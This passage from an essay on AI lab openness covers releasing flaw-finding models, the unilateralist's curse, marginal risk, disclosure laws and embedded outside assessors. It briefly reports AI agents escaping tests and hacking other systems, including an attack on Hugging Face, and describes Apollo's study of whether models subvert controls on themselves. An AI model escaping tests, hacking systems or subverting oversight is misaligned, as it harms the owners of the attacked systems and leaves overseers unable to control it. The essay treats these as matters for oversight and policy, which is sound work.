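| Do defenders need it? | Yes, to write a patch | They need Heron's help, but hosted access would do |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch | A patch for each flaw, but thousands of flaws |
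| Can the defence spread? | Often by automatic update, though hospitals may be slow | The same, but thousands of times |

Heron's weights would be most useful to a group that could run the model but could never have trained it, such as a criminal gang able to rent servers. An intelligence agency might be able to build a similar model itself, and a teenager with a laptop could not run Heron.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that the main difficulty is the number of flaws. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with known patches doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period.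 At that rate they would need nearly four years to patch the rest, while open-weight models are only six or seven months behind.

That comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers don't announce, some of its reports are mistaken, and maintainers presumably fix the most dangerous flaws first. But Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

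In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer known as pancake (2026) describes the problem as the sole maintainer of radare2, a free program of over a million lines that pancake works on as a hobby. In October, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 reports of flaws in radare2, and pancake found no false positives among them. The project's policy was to fix and disclose every known flaw within 24 hours.

AI could help write the patches, though it is not yet clear how well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a patch that closed every known route for an attack without breaking something else. These were hard cases, and stronger models have come out since. Anthropic reported better results from companies that were fixing their own code. They had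 patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using an earlier Claude model.

Attackers can act as soon as they find one flaw that still works. At present, openly releasing a model as good as the best flaw-finders would probably help attackers more than defenders. That may change if developers routinely use such models to find flaws before shipping software. Publishing a single flaw is still sensible once users have had time to install the patch.

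### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can happen even if every lab means well and most of them judge correctly. Suppose that ten labs each have a model like Heron and that releasing its weights would in fact be a mistake. Each lab has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that at least one lab releases the weights is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%

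The most optimistic lab in effect decides for everyone whether to publish a breakthrough, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem.

A lab that publishes the method behind such a model makes the curse worse, because more labs can then build one. The chance of a mistaken release is 14% with three capable labs and 79% with thirty.

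The calculation assumes that a single release does the damage, which is fair for weights but less so for hosted access. It also assumes that the labs make their mistakes independently, but they run similar tests and read the same research. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of damage would be 5% no matter how many labs there were. But commercial pressure could raise each lab's chance of error well above 5%.

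The labs could reduce the danger by sharing their evidence or agreeing to a vote. If six of the ten labs had to approve a release, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about three in a million, again assuming independent errors. In 1974, biologists similarly suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

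Labs that cannot talk to one another can still be more cautious. If a lab is the only one that wants to release a breakthrough, it should suspect that it has made a mistake. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who can act alone can largely avoid the unilateralist's curse if they allow for their own fallibility.

The same arithmetic can produce too much caution. Suppose a release would be safe and useful, but all ten labs have to approve it and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one lab blocks it is then 40%, and if one does, hospitals can't use the model to find their own flaws.

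*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* highlights an awkward admission by Bostrom and colleagues that people who acted against their contemporaries' views may have done more good than harm over history. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they needed more people to act alone.

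History is also a better guide to mistakes people could correct than to those they couldn't. In 1859 a landowner released no more than two dozen rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could undo the release. Releasing a model's weights is more like this than like publishing an unpopular opinion, because nobody can recall the copies.

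### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that assessments of open weights should measure marginal risk, the danger the weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If criminals break into 100 hospitals a year and would break into 110 with Heron's weights, the marginal risk is ten more break-ins a year. If hospitals could also use the weights to prevent 15 of those 110 break-ins, 95 would remain, and the release would make hospitals safer overall.

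Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for such an assessment: identifying the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, considering how defenders could respond, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that the analyses in six of seven earlier misuse studies were incomplete.

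"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" finds that open image models added considerable risk, because people could adapt them to make sexual images of a particular person without consent, and there was no good defence. It rates the marginal risk from AI that finds software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use AI too, with better access to their own systems.

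That second judgment, from February 2024, depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, that defenders would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between the two sides.

The assumption about tools still seems to hold. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result that the testing firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a British and American government test of another Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study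 shows*, 2026). By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026).

The other two assumptions look weaker. Large companies have invested heavily, but a volunteer such as pancake can't. The backlog of unpatched flaws also suggests that the balance has changed. The marginal risk now depends greatly on which model a lab releases. Releasing another model as good as GLM-5.3 would add little risk, because criminals can already download GLM-5.3. Releasing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would add far more.

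The baseline should include only tools that criminals can get, which excludes a model that only a few vetted companies can use. The baseline also rises with each release, so small increases in danger can add up, as they could have with GPT-2. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risk against the benefits of a release or what would be lost by withholding it, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

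### Options between release and secrecy

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, discusses ways to get the benefits of open models, such as outside oversight and less centralised control, without giving everyone the weights. In 2026, labs tried several such options on models that find flaws.

One approach is to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April and announced in June that it would add about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The disadvantage is that the lab chooses the defenders, and it is more likely to choose a well-known bank than a hobbyist whose code the bank relies on.

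A lab can reach the hobbyist by sharing the model's findings. Anthropic's scanner sends maintainers reports and proposed fixes for free (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Pancake received the 372 reports this way. Maintainers get much of the benefit without criminals getting the model, but someone still has to make the repairs.

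Another option is to publish after a delay. By convention, researchers disclose a software flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The delay protects users only if the maintainer hears about the flaw early in that period. Garrity found that after five months only about a tenth of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached its ledger, mostly because people had to check them first. Somebody else could have discovered the rest in the meantime.

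A lab can also prove that it knows something without revealing it. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the hash matches. A lab could do the same with a dangerous research method and later prove that it had the method first, so it would not need to publish early to secure the credit.

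### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The hardest case is a capability that nobody, including the lab that developed it, yet knows how to use safely. Outside researchers might find a danger or safeguard that the lab's staff would miss, and some problems appear only when many people use a system. Withholding the capability may therefore prevent the research that would make it safe.

But learning from outsiders doesn't require a full release. Suppose Heron's developer thinks there is an 80% chance that releasing the weights would do 50 units of good and a 20% chance that it would do 300 units of harm. The expected value of releasing now is:

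0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = 40 − 60 = −20

Permanent secrecy has a value of 0, so it is better than immediate release. Now suppose the developer first lets 100 hospital security teams use Heron through hosted access for three months, at a cost of 5 units. If this trial shows reliably whether release would be harmful, the developer can release the weights only in the good case:

0.8 × 50 − 5 = +35

The trial is much better than either alternative. With no false alarms, a trial that detected only half of the bad cases would still have a value of 40 − 30 − 5, or +5. If it detected fewer than about 42% of them, permanent secrecy would be better. The example ignores any harm during the trial, and 100 friendly hospitals might not discover what a determined criminal would try. The developer could reduce both problems by including professional attackers among the testers and widening access gradually,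 while it can still switch Heron off.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It therefore worked with selected partners and planned a general release once it had better safeguards.

There are good reasons to make the lab prove its case before an irreversible release. It knows the most about the model, chooses the timing and may profit, while other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong. The unilateralist's curse also means that the lab most eager to release is the most likely to have misjudged the danger, so it should have to persuade someone outside the lab.

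The main objection is that nobody can prove a new technology safe. If labs had to, they could release almost nothing, and defenders would lose tools they badly need. A strict rule could also give a company a respectable excuse for secrecy that mostly protects its sales. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but a much weaker one to requiring labs to show, with evidence that outsiders have examined, that the marginal risk is small compared with the benefits and that they could not learn much more from a reversible trial.

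For most other work a lab might share, whoever wants to withhold it should have to justify doing so. An ordinary mathematical proof or a new way of monitoring models is unlikely to help an attacker much, and Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good unless it reveals too much else. A lab that keeps such work secret should be able to name a specific danger, and if its real reason is competition, it should say so.

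Decisions to withhold should also have a review date. Heron's developer could report the hospital flaws privately at once, publish its safety tests, announce that Heron can find such flaws, and withhold the weights for six months while hospitals install patches. If criminals could download an equally capable model by then, withholding Heron would no longer protect many hospitals, and its developer would need a new reason to keep withholding it.

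## What do other leading labs and the law treat as normal disclosure?

Leading closed labs now usually publish a long report on a new model's risks but very little about how they made it. Laws in California and the European Union require much the same. Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, release the weights and often explain their methods, but tend to write less about the risks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors see private evidence about safety, though the public can read only some of it.

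### Anthropic

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it did this because AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

Anthropic published a 244-page model card (its term for a system card), so outsiders could at least read about the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling. But a researcher who doubted one of Anthropic's test results couldn't repeat the test.

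When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it added partners in more than 15 countries, including in new industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, and it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The project had about 200 members, roughly one in a thousand of the organisations that Anthropic thought would need them.

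Anthropic has since changed what it restricts. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been on general sale since 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 is only for vetted organisations. Fable declines risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or hands them to another Claude model, while Mythos answers more of them. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both in November. The US government has also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

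Anthropic relied on choosing its users well for Mythos Preview, but for Fable it relies on safeguards that anyone can try to break. By September it evidently thought it had developed the safeguards it lacked in the spring. Outsiders can partly test that judgment by using Fable, but a criminal who finds a way around the safeguards has no reason to tell anyone.

Anthropic is more open about what its models discover. In July its researchers used Mythos Preview to find two attacks on cryptography, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects systems in current use. Anthropic told the US government and industry partners in advance and agreed the timing of the HAWK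 disclosure with the scheme's designers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Anthropic also built a public test with three universities to measure how well language models break ciphers, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Cryptographers can check the attacks and compare other models without access to Mythos Preview.

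### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind became more secretive about its methods in 2025, reportedly because of competition. Heikkilä and Morris (2025) spoke to seven current and former researchers for the Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*. The researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a tougher internal review. One researcher could not imagine Google publishing the transformer papers today. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in 2017. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

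An embargo is milder than permanent secrecy, and it has an end date. But a six-month embargo lasts about as long as the gap Barry found between the best closed and open models at hacking. A rival may work out the technique for itself before it can read the paper.

Google was also late in publishing information about Gemini 2.5 Pro's risks. It made the model available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. According to Zeff (2025), in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, Google explained that the first release was experimental. That is a poor excuse if the public can already use the model, since an experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one.

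DeepMind had less to lose by disclosing the weaknesses in RSA encryption that it announced in early November 2026. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

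Longer keys already provide a defence because they are harder to factor, and the US standards body NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for signatures more than a decade ago. The organisations at risk are those that never updated their old equipment. News of the weaknesses gives them a reason to act, and competitors learn almost nothing from it about how Google trains its models. The embargoed papers are harder to release because they would help competitors.

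### Open-weight developers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning and published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. It also explained in a paper how it trained the model, largely by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a program could check, but it did not publish the training data. The revised version of the paper that Nature published that September contained more about safety, partly because of reviewers' comments.

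DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its work in a 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. He thought secrecy could protect a company only briefly when technology was changing so fast, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. In his view, the company lost little by publishing and earned respect, which attracted talented people. In 2016, Sutskever had given Musk almost the same reason for OpenAI's early openness.

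Developers who are behind also have less to protect. DeepSeek says its V4 model is three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If DeepSeek offered V4 only as a hosted service, many customers would prefer a better one from the United States. By releasing the weights, DeepSeek offers something the leading developers mostly don't. Alibaba has another reason to release weights, because it rents out servers on which customers can run its Qwen models.

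These reasons may not last. Alibaba has offered some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as hosted services, and other developers could do the same once they have something that rivals would want to copy. The reasons also have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 although it was better at hacking than any other open model.

### What must developers disclose by law?

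Three laws now cover the largest AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles it after amendments in 2026. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out in more detail how developers can comply. The table shows the main duties and their status in December 2026.

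| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Much the same developers | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data and, under the code, summaries of risk documents where necessary |
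| What they send to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | Incident reports, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Technical documentation, risk assessments and incident reports |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
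| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its methods, code or weights. European officials can ask a developer to describe how it trained a model, but they must protect the developer's trade secrets. The EU does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, including for open-weight models.

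California requires a large developer to publish its report no later than the model, so it can't wait three weeks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

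Developers in California may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. If Heron's developer had to publish a framework, it could remove the name of a hospital whose software was still unpatched, or the technique that made Heron good at finding flaws, by calling that technique a trade secret. The law allows both reasons, so readers would have to check the developer's explanation to see whether a redaction was meant to protect patients or the company's sales.

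The public learns even less from reports to officials. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries about internal use, both of which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents that does not name the companies.

The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without any injury, but only if a model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during tests and, as far as is known, injured nobody.

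The EU may soon settle a similar question. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law covers models more fully after release, but in both companies' cases the hacking happened before release.

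### What may outside assessors see and publish?

The research organisation Apollo Research made the same complaint about outside tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But outsiders have often seen only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, so such tests could not have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every use of the model.

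An embedded assessor works inside the company and can look at both. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

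Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers had to rely on the reviewers' word and Anthropic's restraint.

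Sam Altman promised in September that assessors at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit will have six weeks from early December to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report. However, OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

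Transluce has some protection. It can publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, and say whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can bring disputes to the committee. This gives the committee a source of evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's managers. Few people outside the company had known whether it already had one.

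Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anybody would notice. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

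Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitor's records. If the records are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and without it readers will learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, but it also makes it hard to report failures that left no evidence.

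Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI has fallen far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's assessors until OpenAI knows about it, so an employee with a complaint might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise but is glad that it chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

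OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for evidence that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves by trusting it less. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates these cases. Its rules for security flaws, which include warning the developer in advance, cover flaws that are widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon help an attacker do harm and have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into a different category.

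### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the first major result of this deeper access on 5 November 2026. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because safety work may not keep up if AI systems build their successors ever faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

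The main measurement combines scores on many tests into one index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that it was very unsure.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration was smaller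 than it looks. An independent statistician would want the underlying data to choose between these explanations.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

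Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this assessment, although it had announced in October that it would limit redactions to narrow categories. METR began work in August, before the announcement, so the older terms may still have applied. Future reports should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. Suppose Heron's developer has doubled its speed and an assessor finds out why. A chart shows that one way of using AI to design experiments saved four months, while five others saved nothing. The chart is excellent evidence that AI is speeding up research, but every competitor could also use it to see which of the six to copy. Publishing it could cause the acceleration that the assessor was warning about.

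OpenAI did not foresee this difficulty in its Charter, where it treated ordinary research and safety research as easy to tell apart. Evidence about how fast a lab is improving is relevant to both. Anthropic's reason is also convenient, because a company that cared only about its lead would want to redact the same chart.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) against relying on private verdicts. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that somebody could simply verify. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails for this reason. An examiner who reports that a bank has too little capital is applying published rules, so outsiders know roughly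 what the verdict means without seeing the accounts. METR had to interpret evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible readings, so other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

Anthropic could reduce the secrecy without helping competitors much. It could show the complete evidence to a second assessor and let the two assessors publish their disagreements. It could also promise to release the redacted parts after a year, when rivals would probably have discovered most of the techniques themselves. That release would come too late to help decide what to do about the acceleration now, but it would show whether METR's judgment had been sound.

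The public can learn things from even a heavily redacted assessment that a company's own report leaves out. In August Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it misled readers about how close the estimate was to two.

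METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what to conclude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

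### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the third edition of an index that scores AI companies on openness. It rates 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and what happens after its release. Companies could report on themselves, and the researchers collected public information about those that didn't.

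In the first edition, from 2023, the average score was 37 and OpenAI scored 48. In 2024, the average was 58 and OpenAI scored 49. In the latest edition, the average fell to about 41 and OpenAI's score fell to 35.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 |
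| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition left out five of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition, including the most open, an academic and industry project called BigCode. Four newcomers with low scores replaced them. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell less, from about 55 to 49. IBM's score rose, however, and without it the average for the other eight fell from about 54 to 43.5. The researchers also changed some indicators, adding ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so part of the remaining fall may reflect a harder test.

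OpenAI's 14-point fall is too large to dismiss in this way, though some of it may have the same cause. The researchers found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Secrecy about use and its effects matters for safety. A lab can describe hundreds of tests it ran before a release and still not publish how often people used the model to commit fraud.

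DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored below OpenAI on the index although they had released weights that anyone could download. The index also covers training data and how people use a model, which releasing weights does not disclose. A company can therefore score low while offering the kind of openness that security researchers may need most and that carries the greatest danger of misuse.

The index covers only what companies disclose publicly, so a company gets no credit for showing METR its private data unless METR or the company publishes some of it. The index also came out before OpenAI published its perplexity scores or let in embedded assessors. The next edition will be a better test of whether these steps have made OpenAI more transparent overall.

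### Has safety research replaced what labs no longer publish?

The Charter's first prediction, that labs would publish less ordinary research, has held up fairly well among the closed labs, but competition explains more of the decline than the Charter suggested. DeepMind's embargo was reportedly meant to protect its lead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety-related information private: it could help malicious people, or it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Mythos Preview is a clearer case of secrecy for safety reasons, but Anthropic was withholding access to a model, which is a different decision from withholding a paper.

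The second prediction was that labs would share more safety research. They do publish more safety documents than in 2018, when system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks were not yet standard practice. Some of these contain research that others can reuse, such as the cryptography test that Anthropic built with academics. Much of the rest describes a company's tests of its own model, and the law now requires some of that.

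Publishing more documents does not necessarily let outsiders check more of a lab's claims. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied substantially on internal evidence, including a staff survey. In the review, published that May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR had seen some of the evidence that was missing from the public report.

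METR also compared several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, then approved which private facts METR could disclose. A company that takes part in such a study submits to more scrutiny than one that publishes another 200 pages about itself.

It helps to ask whether an outsider could show that a published safety claim was false. Suppose Heron's developer writes that Heron refuses 99% of requests for help in attacking a hospital. If the public can use Heron, a researcher can send it 1,000 such requests. If Heron refuses only 900, the researcher can publish the requests so that others can repeat the test. If only the developer's staff can use Heron, 50 more pages about its refusals would not let outsiders check the claim, but an assessor given access could count the refusals. Under Transluce's present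 terms at OpenAI, the assessor would have to leave that count out of the public report and give it to the Safety and Security Committee.
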